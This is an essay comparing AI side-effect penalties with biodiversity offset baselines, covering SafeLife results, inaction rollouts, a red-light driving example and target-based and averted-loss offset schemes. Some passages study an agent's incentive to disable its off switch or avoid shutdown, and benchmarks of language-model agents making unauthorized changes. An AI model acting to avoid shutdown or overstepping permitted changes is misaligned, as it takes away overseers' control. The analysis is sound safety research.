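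The agent explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into a single number. That number became the reward for one auxiliary goal, because random goals would have been too hard to learn in such a large world. The researchers compared this agent with one that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of those without a penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty |
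|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns, with random growth | 39% | 11% higher |

Turner and colleagues also tried a plain penalty for any difference from the starting state. In two worlds without random growth, where the agent removed red cells or built among more green cells, this penalty caused fewer side effects than attainable utility but earned less reward. In the world with random growth, the fixed baseline failed as it had with the sushi, and the agent wandered about and usually earned nothing.

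The results are encouraging for a method given no instructions about green cells, but the researchers tested agents on the same levels they had trained on. Side effects tended to increase as the number of levels grew. Raising the penalty weight to five times its usual value made the agent more cautious, and raising it further made the agent stop moving.

The test itself used a different baseline from the penalty. SafeLife scores side effects against initial inaction, while the penalty used stepwise inaction.

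### The falling vase

A stepwise penalty can miss an effect that takes time to appear. Vika gives the example of an agent that drops a vase from a high-rise building. One step later, the vase is in the air and still intact, so a deviation measure that counts broken vases is zero for both the actual state and the reference state. By the time the vase hits the ground, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing in the last step, so the baseline already includes the broken vase and the agent is never penalized. In this case, the stepwise baseline does absorb a loss that was never penalized, just as the conservationists' shifting baseline absorbs losses that were never compensated.

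A measure based on future options can detect the loss earlier, but not if the agent still has time to intervene. Turner and colleagues show this with an off switch that will shut the agent down unless the agent disables it within two steps. The only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on. Disabling the switch at the first step changes the agent's prospects little compared with waiting, because the agent could still disable it at the second, so the penalty is 1. If the comparison were with being shut down, the penalty would be 1/(1 − γ), or 250 when γ is 0.996.

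The usual fix is to use inaction rollouts, which simulate what would happen if the agent did nothing from a given state onwards. The programmer runs one rollout from the actual state and one from the reference state, then compares them. The falling vase breaks in the first rollout but stays whole in the second, where the agent is still holding it, so the agent receives a penalty when it lets go.

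Turner and colleagues compared the two simulations at a single future step, so their method could miss anything that happened later. Krakovna and colleagues instead added up the differences at all future steps. In simplified form, with d_k as the deviation between the two simulations k steps ahead:

d = (1 − γ) · (d_0 + γ·d_1 + γ²·d_2 + …)

If the vase breaks after five steps and a broken vase counts as 4, all the terms before the fifth are zero and the rest add up to 4γ⁵. With γ at 0.99, the agent's penalty for dropping it is about 3.8, and harm further in the future counts for less.

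### The red light

Rollouts penalize the agent for causing a delayed harm, but they don't give it a reason to prevent the harm afterwards. In Vika's example, an agent has to drive along a straight road. Once it accelerates, the car keeps moving at the same speed if the agent does nothing. Further along, a pedestrian is crossing at a red light.

When the agent accelerates, the rollout predicts that the car will hit the pedestrian, and the agent immediately receives a penalty. By the time the car reaches the light, it will hit the pedestrian if the agent does nothing. Driving on therefore adds no further penalty, but braking probably would, since it changes the default outcome.

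Suppose reaching the destination is worth 50, the death counts as a deviation of 20, and λ is 1. Leaving aside the effects of moving the car itself, the choices score:

Drive through the red light: 50 − 20 = 30

Stop, then continue: 50 − 20 = 30 if only losses count, or 50 − 20 − 20 = 10 if every change counts

Never set off: 0

At best, the agent has no preference between stopping and killing the pedestrian, and any small reward for arriving sooner makes it prefer killing the pedestrian. No value of λ makes it both set off and prefer to stop at the light. With λ at 3, for example, both ways of driving score below zero, so the agent stays at home.

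An initial inaction baseline gives the agent a reason to stop, because if the agent had never acted, the car would not have moved and the pedestrian would have crossed safely. But it also brings back the agent's reason to break the vase it rescued. With a baseline that moves forward, an agent that opens a door on its way out likewise has no reason to close it.

A commenter on the post suggested comparing both options with the current state, in which the pedestrian is alive. This is the closest AI equivalent of measuring habitat from its current state. Alex Turner, who had introduced the stepwise baseline, liked the idea but thought it would give the agent a strong reason to avoid being switched off, because the agent is running now and letting someone shut it down would count as a large change. He also suggested training a simple policy to represent normal behaviour and using that as the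 baseline instead of doing nothing. For a car, such a policy might stop at red lights, but someone would first have to decide what counts as normal.

### An agent that pays to restrict itself

Stuart Armstrong, who with Levinstein had proposed comparing an AI with a world where nobody switched it on, replied to Vika's post that the stepwise penalty is time-inconsistent. An agent is time-inconsistent if it would give up reward now to limit what it can choose later. In the red-light example, an automatic brake would stop the car even if the agent did nothing, so the rollout would predict no death and the journey would score 50 instead of 30. The agent would therefore give up almost 20 points to have the brake fitted before setting off. Yet if it reached the light without the brake, it would have no reason to press the pedal itself.

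A brake would be a welcome restriction, but Armstrong's argument also applies to useless restrictions. Suppose a robot must walk eight squares east to a blue button, and a red button lies three squares south of the middle of the route. The only auxiliary goal is to reach the red button, and its value is 0.9^n when the robot is n steps from that button.

The robot starts 7 steps from the red button, comes within 3 steps of it, and finishes 7 steps away. Its prospects of reaching the button rise from 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, to 0.9³, or about 0.73, then fall back to 0.48. The penalty counts both the rise and the fall, so it totals about 0.50.

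Now suppose the robot can block itself from moving south for the next 20 turns, with the penalty as the only downside. It could then reach the red button only after 23 steps, which makes that goal worth about 0.09. The robot receives a single penalty of about 0.39. For the rest of its walk, it would reach the red button equally soon whether it moves or stands still, so it receives no further penalty. Blocking itself lowers its total penalty by about 0.11, even though it was never going to move south.

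The robot gains by changing what it could have done rather than what it does. Similar cases arise with the starting-state and initial inaction baselines, so this is a problem for the deviation measure as well as the baseline. One reply is that the inconsistency depends partly on how the state is described. If the state includes a record of whether the robot has blocked itself, the robot's preferences can be consistent over time. But it still gains by disabling itself, which its designers did not want.

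### Language-model agents

Much of the recent work concerns language models that act through tools, such as programs for sending emails or editing files. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that researchers have mostly studied these agents' side effects through evaluations. Among the newer proposals, the closest descendant of attainable utility preservation is Overman and Bayati's method in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026). It penalizes an action when a group of overseers scores it very differently from a cautious default, and it adjusts the weight of the penalty as the agent works.

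Other researchers avoid the counterfactual by asking what the user permitted. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) defines collateral damage as every change an agent makes outside a list of authorized changes. If a user asks it to reschedule one meeting, cancelling the whole series is collateral damage. Its benchmark has 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Across 2,211 runs by 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the agents achieved the user's goal 89.2% of the time and caused collateral damage in 15.2% of runs, with rates for individual models ranging from 5.5% to 25.9%.

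Much of the damage came from ambiguous requests, such as forwarding an email when two messages matched the description. In these tasks, any change the agent made before asking a question counted as a violation, and 38.8% of runs had one. In the other tasks, 4.1% of the successful runs included an unauthorized change. A list of permissions needs no forecast and can't give an agent a reason to interfere with other people. But someone has to write the list for each task, which impact penalties were meant to make unnecessary. A breach of the list also isn't necessarily harmful.

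Another approach is to ask before each action whether anyone could undo it. *POLAR* (2026) scores tool calls this way, giving zero to those that use something up irreversibly. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort calls into five classes and cite relative reachability as a forerunner. Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 tools, and one of the two then reviewed a sample of 150 with AI assistance. The reviewer left two unrated for lack of evidence. Only about half of the other 148 ratings matched the draft, so reversibility is evidently hard to judge even for a single tool call.

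Their experiments also show why returning to the starting state can be the wrong way to undo a change. They let an agent edit a text file, had someone else edit it afterwards, and then restored the copy saved before the agent's edit. This returned the file exactly to its starting state but erased the other person's work. Deleting a database table that an agent had created likewise erased a row that someone had since added. A method that compared the saved copy with both later versions of the file could remove the agent's edit and keep the other person's if the two had changed separate paragraphs. Where their edits overlapped, it left the conflict unresolved.

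## Choosing the desired state first

Some conservationists want governments to decide first how much forest a country should have, then measure losses and gains against that target. A survey can show how much forest the country had in 2020, and a forecast can estimate how much it would have in 2030 without a mine, but neither determines what the target should be. With a target of 1,100 units, the invented region was already 100 units short in 2020, before anyone built the mine, and 200 short in both 2025 and 2030.

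### From a target to a ratio

*Moving from biodiversity offsets to a target-based approach for ecological compensation* (Simmonds, Sonter and colleagues, 2019) works out how such a target could determine what each developer owes. A government first sets a target for a species or ecosystem across its whole territory. The target has to be an amount, not a rate of change or a list of actions. France, for example, pledged to maintain a population of 500 wolves from 2018 to 2023.

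If the species or ecosystem is below its target, a developer has to create more habitat than it destroys. If it is at the target, the developer has to create as much as it destroys. If it is above the target, the developer may protect existing habitat instead, and the total falls towards the target. Simmonds and colleagues call this managed net loss. They would allow it only in exceptional cases, where the habitat is common and widespread, can lose some of its area and still function, and the public accepts the loss.

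Let B be the target and x the current amount. Of this, x_p is effectively protected and x_a could still be lost. For a depleted ecosystem, the number of new units a developer owes for each unit destroyed is:

(B − x_p) / x_a

In the paper's example, the target is 1,000 units and only 600 remain, 200 of them protected. The ratio is (1,000 − 200) / 400, or 2, because developers might eventually destroy all 400 unprotected units. At 2:1 they would have created 800 by then, which together with the protected 200 makes 1,000. If only 300 units remained, with the same 200 protected, the ratio would be 8.

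For an ecosystem above its target, the developer owes this many units of newly protected habitat for each unit destroyed:

(B − x_p) / (x − B)

For an ecosystem with 1,400 units, 200 of them protected, and the same target, the ratio is 800 / 400, again 2. When no unprotected habitat is left, developers have destroyed 400 units and protected 800 more, and the total is 1,000. Although both ratios are 2:1, destroying 100 units and offsetting the loss raises the total in the depleted ecosystem from 600 to 700 but lowers it in the other from 1,400 to 1,300.

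The second ratio becomes very high when an ecosystem is close to its target. An ecosystem with 10,000 units, a target of 9,900 and no protection has a ratio of 99:1. But if protected areas already contain more than the target, developers owe nothing.

The government calculates these ratios once, when the scheme begins, and applies them to every project. As with a fixed baseline, developers have no forecast to exaggerate. But the basic ratios assume that restoration works immediately and that everyone who causes a loss compensates for it. In the invented region, with nothing protected, the ratio would be 1,100 / 1,000, or 1.1, and the mine's developer would owe 110 new units. The region would still end with only 910 units, because farming, fire and weeds would remove another 100 without compensation.

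Where an ecosystem is declining too fast for restoration to keep up, Simmonds and colleagues would let developers protect existing habitat for a limited period. The government would set an interim floor and switch to requiring new habitat well before the total reached it. If developers protect M units for each unit they destroy, the floor is:

(x_p + M · x) / (1 + M)

With 1,080 units, 200 of them protected, a ratio of 10:1 keeps the total from falling below 1,000. At 5:1 the minimum is 933, and at 1:1 it is 640. A lower ratio is easier on developers at first, but it leaves more to restore later, and the ecosystem may be too small to recover by then.

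### South Africa's retention targets

A 2025 review by Maron and colleagues describes target-based compensation as less common than other offsets. When Simmonds and colleagues wrote their paper, they knew of only one national policy that tied compensation to a target, a 2017 draft from South Africa. Under the draft, developers could build in an ecosystem below its target only in exceptional circumstances. If the ecosystem was above its target, they could compensate by protecting another part of it. The draft left out the phrase "no net loss" because the policy wasn't designed to achieve that.

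The Department of Forestry, Fisheries and the Environment's *National Biodiversity Offset Guideline* (2023) contains the current rules. It defines an ecosystem's target as the minimum share of its historical extent that must stay in good condition to maintain viable examples of it and most of its species. Historical extent means the area the ecosystem covered around 1750, before large-scale land conversion. The target is therefore measured against a fixed baseline, but the obligation depends on how much of the 1750 area people decide to keep.

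Where 30% or less of an ecosystem remains, the basic ratio is 30:1. Between 30% and 70%, it ranges from 22:1 to 1:1, depending on how much remains and how well protected it is. Suppose an ecosystem once covered 10,000 hectares and 3,000 remain, all unprotected. At 30:1, developers could clear about 97 hectares before all the rest was protected. At 1:1, they could clear half of the unprotected area.

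These offsets mostly protect land already in good condition, because the guideline treats restoration on land as unrealistic in most cases. The total area therefore falls with each project. The 2025 review reports that South Africa's policy requires an absolute outcome. For ecosystems above their targets, however, that outcome can be a smaller area than today's.

Biodiversity is irreplaceable if the country couldn't meet a target without it. A developer can't offset damage to such biodiversity, and the guideline calls this damage a fatal flaw in a project. However, officials only have to take the guideline into account and may depart from it if they can justify doing so.

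Under the guideline, offsets must also go beyond conservation that the law already requires or that would have happened anyway. An official therefore still has to judge what would have happened at the offset site without the offset, even though the ratio doesn't depend on the answer.

High offset ratios can require a lot of land. CSIR's *Biodiversity Offset Framework* (2025), prepared for a proposed development at Boegoebaai on the Atlantic coast, estimates that green hydrogen projects there could affect between 21,000 and more than 144,000 hectares. Several of the threatened or narrowly distributed features in the area have high ratios. Even an average ratio of 5:1 would require protecting 105,000 hectares for the smallest version of the project.

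### Who decides how much is enough

The most obvious objection is that a target below the current state permits further loss. South Africa defines its targets as minimums, but managed net loss allows developers to reduce an ecosystem to its minimum. A severe fire or an error in the original estimate can then leave the ecosystem below its target, and restoration may not bring it back. Maron and colleagues (2018) warn that some threatened species may need more habitat than they have now, but still think that trading schemes designed around a desired state may be the most transparent and defensible way to balance conservation and development.

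Someone also has to set the target. Simmonds and colleagues note that South African scientists chose the minimum areas through a scientific process, and they cite work by Desmet and Cowling on the relationship between area and number of species. In its standard form, this relationship is:

share of species kept = (share of area kept)^z

If z is 0.2, an illustrative value, keeping 75% of the species requires about 24% of the original area, and keeping 90% requires about 59%. Ecologists can estimate z, but they can't derive from it whether a country should accept losing a quarter of its species or a tenth.

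South African researchers disagree about the threshold. Crous and Pryke (2024), in *Are we ready for biodiversity offsetting?*, argue that offsetting should not be an option where less than half of an ecosystem remains. They acknowledge that this would stop most new development in the Cape Winelands. They add that developers prefer low, flat land, so offsets could end up mostly on mountains. A target in hectares could then be met while the lowland part of the same ecosystem disappeared.

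A government that wants more development has a reason to choose a low target. Simmonds and colleagues recognise this and insist that governments set targets independently of the compensation scheme. But a government can also weaken a target later. Brazil's Forest Code requires landowners to keep a minimum share of native vegetation. After businesses and landholders complained, politicians relaxed the code, partly by granting an amnesty for illegal clearing on small properties.

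With target-based compensation, people argue about goals instead of forecasts. This is an improvement where developers would otherwise control the forecast, because a national target is public and applies to everyone. But the approach leaves little to distinguish "no net loss" from traditional conservation planning. Maron and colleagues call no net loss compared to "what we want to achieve" an awkward and arguably redundant way of describing such planning.

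### An ideal room

The same redundancy appears in an impact penalty. If a designer replaces the reference state, s′_t, with an ideal state, s*, the penalty becomes λ · d(s_t, s*). An agent whose task is to move a box then also loses reward for every book that someone else left on the floor, and it can reduce the penalty by putting the books away. The penalty has become a second task, which is to bring the whole room closer to the ideal state. A designer who could describe s* completely could have put it in the reward from the start. Researchers proposed impact penalties because nobody can write such a description.

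In the comments on Krakovna's 2020 post (published under the name Vika), Adam Shimi made a less ambitious suggestion, asking whether an impact measure should place a value on its baseline. Under this approach, the agent should act differently if the default outcome is bad, such as a pedestrian's death, and should be penalized for changing the outcome if it is good. Krakovna replied with her distinction between a default and a recommendation. Turner asked how anyone would know what should happen.

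Shimi also thought that killing someone by doing nothing felt different from not killing someone by doing nothing. Krakovna said that impact measures don't make such distinctions. She suggested that his intuition came partly from the word "killing", which implies responsibility, and asked whether the question would remain without that word. The question remains in the red-light example, where the agent set the car in motion.

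### A simple driver instead of the no-op

Turner's alternative to the no-op was the simple policy for normal behaviour, and he thought the agent could be seen as improving on it. If π(s) is the action that the simple policy would take in state s, the attainable utility penalty becomes:

penalty(s, a) = Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, π(s))|

If the simple policy drives to the destination and stops at red lights, setting off is normal and brings no penalty. With the earlier numbers (50 for arriving, 20 for the death and λ = 1), stopping at the light scores 50 and driving through it scores 30, so the agent has a reason to stop that it lacked under the no-op baseline.

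The result depends on which drivers the simple policy learned from. If they ignore that particular light, running it is normal and braking is the deviation. When every change counts, the two scores are then reversed. The designer no longer has to describe good driving but must choose whose driving to copy, which is also a judgement about what should happen.

### Preferences in the arrangement of a room

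One can also infer this information from what people have already done, as Shah and colleagues did when they derived a reward from the starting state. People have usually been acting in an environment for some time before an agent starts, so if a vase is still standing in a busy room, they have probably been walking round it.

For example, suppose a person has crossed a room five times, and a vase stands on the straight path. If the person doesn't care about the vase, each crossing has a 50% chance of breaking it, so it has a 1/32 chance of surviving all five. If the person does care, it certainly survives. An agent that initially considered both possibilities equally likely and finds the vase intact should conclude that there is a 32/33 chance, or about 97%, that the person cares.

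This inference is more informative than a starting-state baseline, which protects everything in the room equally. It lets the agent distinguish a vase that people took trouble to avoid from a sock that nobody has picked up. But the agent needs a model of what people could have done and how reliably they act on their preferences. If the vase stood in a corner where nobody walks, its survival would not be evidence that people wanted it intact.

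Inferring preferences from the state of the world is also less reliable when that state results from neglect or unequal power, because the method can treat a past loss as something people wanted. An agent that saw how far the Aral Sea had shrunk by 2000 might infer that people preferred cotton to the sea. Soviet planners may have, but the fishing communities on the shore had little say.

### Pigeons, cats and people

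The discussion under Vika's post also turned to whether an impact measure can work without any information about what people value.

Armstrong argued that it can't, because a measure has to distinguish a pedestrian's death, which is bad, from a pigeon flying off the road, which is fine. Krakovna replied that measures based on future options already do this, since hitting the pedestrian eliminates more options. Koen Holtman, who has also worked on impact measures, offered a harder case in which an agent must drive over one person, some number of pigeons or some number of cats. People have particular views about how these lives compare, and he doubted that a designer could reproduce those views by adjusting a few constants in a formula about lost options.

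Relative reachability has the same difficulty with much simpler objects. If a paper cup replaces one of the two vases in the earlier four-square room, breaking the vase or crushing the cup puts 8 of the 16 states out of reach, so each counts as a deviation of 0.5. If the designer gives states with an intact vase three times the weight of the others, breaking the vase counts as 0.75 and crushing the cup still counts as 0.5. The formula now reflects most people's priorities only because the designer chose weights that match them.

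Krakovna agreed that measures would probably need some information of this kind, though she wanted to keep it to a minimum. She thought agents might learn it without human input, by observing how people have arranged the world, and use it to set the weights. Holtman answered that a penalty for departing from the existing world would already contain a huge amount of such information, at least outside toy environments. On his view, researchers who use the present state as a baseline still rely on the values of the people who shaped it.

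Turner wanted impact measures mainly to stop a very capable agent from gaining catastrophic amounts of power. He thought that a clean solution to this problem, if one exists, wouldn't need information about what people value. But preventing every undesirable side effect would require that information. Whether some effects are undesirable depends on people's values, as in the choice between pigeons and cats. Other effects, such as a vase breaking on the other side of the planet, happen too far away to affect the agent's options.

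Impact measures have therefore succeeded only in part. Turner and colleagues' SafeLife agents did less damage to green cells even though no one had specified that green cells mattered, so a measure can protect some things that its designer never listed. But it needs further information to rank those things as people would. Limiting an agent's power may require less of that information, but a designer still has to choose λ, and so decide how much power to allow for the sake of the task.

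## Errors and incentives in estimating the counterfactual

An offset scheme that credits averted losses depends on a forecast of how much nature would have disappeared anyway, and a developer pays less when the forecast loss is larger. Suppose that in the invented region of 1,000 units, the mine's developer this time only protects land and restores nothing. Farming, fire and weeds would remove 100 units over ten years, and protection prevents 60% of that loss. The developer clears 100 units and averts the loss of 60, so the region ends with 860 units, 40 fewer than with neither the mine nor the offset.

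Now suppose the developer tells the regulator that the region was going to lose 200 units. The developer receives credit for 60 per cent of that, or 120 units. It cleared 100, so it reports a net gain of 20, although the true result is still a loss of 40.

A later inspection may not expose the error. The developer forecast 800 units in 2030 without the project and 820 with it. An inspector who counts 860 could conclude that the offset has done better than promised. The more the developer exaggerated the expected decline, the better the project looks, unless someone checks how fast similar, unprotected land actually declined.

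If a developer overstates the decline by a factor of k and provides only as much credit as it owes, the offset makes up for 1/k of what the project destroyed.

### The decline implied by the credits

In *Locking in loss*, Maron, Bull and colleagues (2015) examined the baselines behind offset policies across Australia. Every jurisdiction gave credit for averted losses, but few stated how fast they assumed nature was declining. Where the rate is unstated, it has to be inferred from the credit calculations. For example, if a rule counted four hectares protected for 20 years as a gain of one hectare, that would imply that a quarter of the land would otherwise be lost in that time, or about 1.4% a year.

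The Australian calculations implied that vegetation was declining in extent, condition or both by as much as 4.2% a year, a rate that halves its value in about 16 years. On average, the implied rates were more than five times as steep as recent losses of vegetation. An offset credited at five times the true rate makes up for only a fifth of the damage.

The comparison could be unfair to the policies, because weeds and grazing can ruin a wood that keeps all its trees. But the assumed rates would be plausible only if condition were falling rapidly. Where Maron and colleagues could separate the policies' assumptions about condition from those about extent, they found no assumption of such a rapid decline.

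### How an assumed decline comes true

Suppose another region also has 1,000 units, which are stable, but the regulator believes that 20% of them will disappear. A developer clears 200 units and permanently protects the other 800. The regulator expected 800 units to remain without the development, so it records no net loss. But the region would have kept all 1,000 without the development, so the policy has caused the same decline that the regulator wrongly assumed would happen anyway.

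The Conversation's *Biodiversity offsets could be locking in species decline* points out that the policy would only have kept an existing decline going if the forecast had been accurate. An exaggerated forecast adds to the decline, and Pannell Discussions warns that whatever rate the scheme assumes "will become the reality". So accuracy matters even to someone who accepts a declining baseline.

### New South Wales and the 146-year delay

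Two Australian states have had offsets long enough for researchers to check the forecasts. *Outcomes from 10 years of biodiversity offsetting*, by Gibbons, Macintosh and colleagues, covers a decade of offsets in New South Wales. The state approved the clearing of 21,928 hectares of native vegetation in exchange for 83,459 hectares of offsets, or nearly four hectares for each one cleared. Of the offset area, 82% received credit for averted losses, which built up more slowly than forecast under the policy.

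*Lessons from 10 years of biodiversity offsetting in New South Wales* (Gibbons 2017) reports that the policy assumed unprotected vegetation would disappear at 0.50% a year, while the actual rate was 0.13%. On the roughly 68,000 hectares that relied on averted loss, protection would save about 340 hectares in the first year at the assumed rate, but only about 90 at the actual rate. The state had approved the clearing of nearly 2,200 hectares a year on average. Gibbons and colleagues estimated that the area of native vegetation would take 146 years to reach no net loss.

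The estimate of 146 years rests on a rather rough counterfactual, the region's long-term rate of deforestation, and the offset land may have been in more or less danger of being cleared than average. Less danger seems more likely because, according to Gibbons, developers who built on flat, fertile land tended to provide offsets on steeper, poorer land, which farmers have less reason to clear. If so, the estimate is too short.

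### Matched land in Victoria

*Evaluating the impact of biodiversity offsetting on native vegetation* (zu Ermgassen, Devenish and colleagues, 2023) used a closer comparison to study 196 parcels of land in Victoria that owners had enrolled as offsets between 2006 and 2008. It used satellite data to track changes in the parcels' woody vegetation cover from 2008 to 2018. On 142 parcels, woody vegetation already covered more than 95% of the ground, so the offsets could do little for its extent except prevent losses. The other 54 had room for regrowth.

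The researchers estimated the counterfactual in two ways. They searched 364,290 other parcels for ones that matched the offsets in rainfall, slope, soil, land use, distance from roads and existing vegetation. They also compared the offsets with land that owners did not enroll until 2017–2019, at the end of the study. These later offsets were physically less similar to the early ones, but their owners had also chosen to join the scheme and may have treated their land similarly.

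| Early offsets | Against matched land | Against future offsets |
|---|---|---|
| Already wooded (2,702 hectares) | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |
| With room for regrowth (501 hectares) | About 138 hectares gained in ten years | About 74 hectares gained, but no detectable gain without one burnt property |

Cover rose by 0.2 percentage points on the wooded offsets and fell by 1.3 on the matched land. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09), though that doesn't rule out an effect. Even if the offsets caused all of it, 1.5 points on 2,702 hectares is only about 40 hectares in ten years. Cover on the future offsets rose by 0.1 points, almost the same as on the wooded offsets.

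The regrowth result depends on one property, which contained 12 of the early offsets and burnt completely in the Black Saturday fires of 2009. Vegetation can recover quickly after a fire whether or not the land is an offset. Without that property, the gain over the future offsets was no longer distinguishable from zero.

The study also shows why a before-and-after comparison would have misled the government. Vegetation increased on the offset land over the decade, but it recovered across Victoria after a long drought ended in 2010, so much of the growth would have happened without the scheme. The owners who volunteered may also have been people who would have looked after their trees anyway, the problem that Ferraro and Pattanayak had described with their imaginary programme in Costa Rica. The weaker effect in the comparison with future offsets fits this explanation, but it also fits others,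 such as owners improving their land in the hope of selling credits later, which would hide a real effect of the scheme.

It is harder to establish whether Victoria reached its goal of a net gain, because the government publishes little about what developers cleared. According to one official document, 245 hectares were cleared under the policy in about a year. zu Ermgassen and colleagues estimate that three years' worth of offsets added between 0 and 180 hectares of woody vegetation in a decade. The two figures aren't exactly comparable, because some of the cleared land may have been grassland and satellites can't show whether a wood has fewer weeds, but they still make a net gain improbable.

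Victoria later revised its policy, but the problem seems to have persisted. *Evaluation of averted loss gains under Victorian biodiversity offset policy* (2024) examined five exchanges that the state permitted in 2019 and 2020. The policy probably overestimated the gains from averted loss by a factor of 3 to 240, compared with plausible counterfactuals. If that held throughout the scheme, up to 86% of the offsets that developers bought would fail to compensate for the damage, but five cases are too few to show that it does.

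### Who gains from a gloomy forecast

A developer can benefit twice from a baseline that exaggerates decline. It makes protecting the offset site look more valuable, as Maron and colleagues note in their 2025 review. It also makes the damage at the site the developer clears look smaller, because the habitat there would supposedly have deteriorated anyway.

Suppose a developer clears 100 units of habitat and protects 400 elsewhere, and claims that both sites would otherwise have declined by 20%. On these figures, the project destroys 80 units of habitat that would have survived and prevents the loss of another 80, so there is no net loss. If the true decline would have been 5%, the project destroys 95 units and prevents the loss of 20, for a net loss of 75.

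The landowner who sells the offset also benefits, since a forecast of steeper decline turns the same wood into more credits. Unlike buyers in most markets, a developer who needs credits only to satisfy a permit has no reason to check their quality.

Honest people can also overestimate future losses. Maseyk, Maron and colleagues (2020), in *Improving averted loss estimates for better biodiversity outcomes from offset exchanges*, describe three biases that inflate forecasts. People who fear losing a rare species focus on how bad the loss would be instead of how likely it is. They give too much weight to a recent development nearby. When the chances are very uncertain, they tend to ignore probability. A conservationist who overestimates the danger to one wood can therefore help a developer justify destroying another.

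The policy can also change the decline itself. In *Perverse incentives risk undermining biodiversity offset policies*, Gordon, Bull and colleagues (2015) identified four perverse incentives that could arise even under a well-designed policy. One is to entrench or worsen the background decline, and another is to wind back conservation unrelated to offsets. If a government protects a forest by law, nobody can sell credits for saving it. The Conversation linked some of the unease about the Wild Rivers declarations, which increased protection on Cape York in Queensland, to this loss of potential credits.

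An individual owner can act on the same incentive by inventing a threat. Someone who doesn't intend to clear a wood can apply for permission to clear it, then be paid to leave it standing. Maseyk and colleagues warn that requiring evidence about each site, though sensible, could encourage this, and they want regulators to check that declared plans are genuine.

### The same problem with forest carbon

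REDD+ projects that protect forests to sell carbon credits rely on the same kind of forecast, and buyers may use the credits to offset their own emissions. According to Maron and colleagues' 2025 review, independent evaluations suggest that shortfalls of 75% or more are common. If a company offsets 100,000 tonnes of emissions with credits that have a 75% shortfall, the forest project has avoided only 25,000 tonnes, and the other 75,000 are uncompensated.

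Habitat offsets require difficult judgements about whether one wood is equivalent to another. Carbon offsets avoid this problem because a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect wherever it comes from, yet their shortfalls are as large. This suggests that a bad forecast of the counterfactual can be enough on its own to make an offset fail.

The projects may still be useful. The same review reports that forest protection for carbon generally achieves ecological outcomes similar to those of protected areas, which are also modest. Protected areas in Queensland prevented deforestation on an estimated 10.5% of their extent over 30 years. A park with that effect has still done some good. Falling short of a forecast matters more for an offset, because someone has cleared forest elsewhere in reliance on that forecast.

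### Making the estimate harder to bend

Maseyk and colleagues propose a standard calculation for the gain from protecting a site:

G = (P_wo − P_o) · A

The gain from an offset is A × (P_wo − P_o), where A is the area of the site and P_wo and P_o are the probabilities of losing it without and with the offset. For example, if a 500-hectare site has an 8% chance of being cleared within 20 years, and protection reduces this to 2%, the gain is 0.06 × 500, or 30 hectares. Protecting 500 hectares counts as a gain of 500 only if someone would otherwise have cleared all of it immediately.

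To estimate P_wo, they would start from recent losses at similar sites instead of the developer's opinion. They used satellite images to calculate the average deforestation rate from 2005 to 2014 in each local government area in Australia, then multiplied it by 20 because federal policy looks 20 years ahead. A developer who claimed a higher rate would have to publish evidence that the particular site was in danger. Losses that the law would already require someone to offset would count as zero, as with the mining company and its 560 plants.

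The results give little support to offsets that rely on protection alone. The highest average rate of forest loss in any area was below 1% a year, so less than 20% of that area's forest would disappear in 20 years. Even there, with perfect protection, a developer would have to protect more than five hectares for each hectare it cleared. An offset only as effective as Queensland's protected areas would need nearly ten hectares, and 30 years to break even.

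Pannell Discussions suggests a cap on the rate of decline that anyone may assume. The cap would be based on evidence about similar environments, perhaps from an uncleared reference site in the same region. Officials can apply caps and standard rates without having to win an argument with each developer's consultants. These can still be wrong, because a fall in the price of beef or a new law on clearing can make the last ten years a poor guide to the next twenty. Satellite data are also less reliable for grassland than for forest.

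Even a correct average rate of clearing can lead to credits that prevent no loss, because owners decide which land to offer. Suppose farmers clear the fertile half of a district at 2% a year, and nobody clears the rocky half. The regulator credits every site at the average rate of 1%. Owners of rocky land give up nothing by protecting it, so they can sell credits for less than owners of fertile land, who would give up future crops. Developers buy the cheaper credits, which prevent no clearing.

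Narrower comparisons reduce this problem. The two methods from Victoria make them by matching the land and by comparing volunteers with later volunteers. Both are easier to apply afterwards, so Maseyk and colleagues want regulators to keep monitoring unprotected control sites and to revisit the calculation if the assumed losses do not appear. A regulator could go further and release credits only as the control sites decline, so that the developer, not the habitat, bears the risk of a bad forecast. That would delay many projects for years, and developers would object.

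Who makes the estimate may matter as much as the method. A public agency that publishes one rate of decline for each district has less to gain from estimating a steep decline than a consultant working for a mine. But the agency answers to ministers who may want the mine approved. According to Maron and colleagues' 2025 review, most solutions to poor offset performance have been known for over a decade, and resistance from people who would have to pay more prevents improvement.

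The New Zealand Department of Conservation's accounting tool avoids the dispute by giving no credit for averted loss, which amounts to a return to the fixed baseline. A developer would therefore get no credit for protecting a forest from a real and well-documented threat, even though that may be the most useful thing the developer could do.

### A thousand states instead of one

AI researchers can run the same simulated world twice, whereas ecologists cannot rerun New South Wales without its offset policy. In SafeLife, for example, a programmer can copy the starting grid, run it with and without the agent, and compare the results.

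Even so, a single idle run is a poor baseline there. The grid follows the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which a living cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. These rules can produce chaotic patterns, and some levels contain spawners, which create living cells at random. If a patch had 100 cells that flickered unpredictably, each alive half of the time, snapshots from two separate runs would differ in about 50 cells even if the agent stood still in both.

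Wainwright and Eckersley therefore compare averages. They run the idle grid for as long as the agent's episode lasted, record the next 1,000 states, and calculate how often each type of cell occupied each square. They do the same for the grid the agent left. In the flickering patch, each square is alive about half the time in both records, so the difference is close to zero. If the agent destroyed a stable green pattern, the pattern's squares are full in the idle grid's record and empty in the other.

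They then measure how much work it would take to rearrange one set of averages into the other, which is called the earth mover's distance. Moving a cell by one square counts as about 0.2, moving it by five squares as about 0.76, and creating or destroying a cell as 1.

Taking all 1,000 states from one run works only if a long run passes through the range of possible outcomes. This is roughly true in SafeLife, since patterns either settle down or keep regrowing within a short time. The method would fail for a house with a faulty heater, because a single run would either include a fire or not, and extending it would not show how likely a fire had been.

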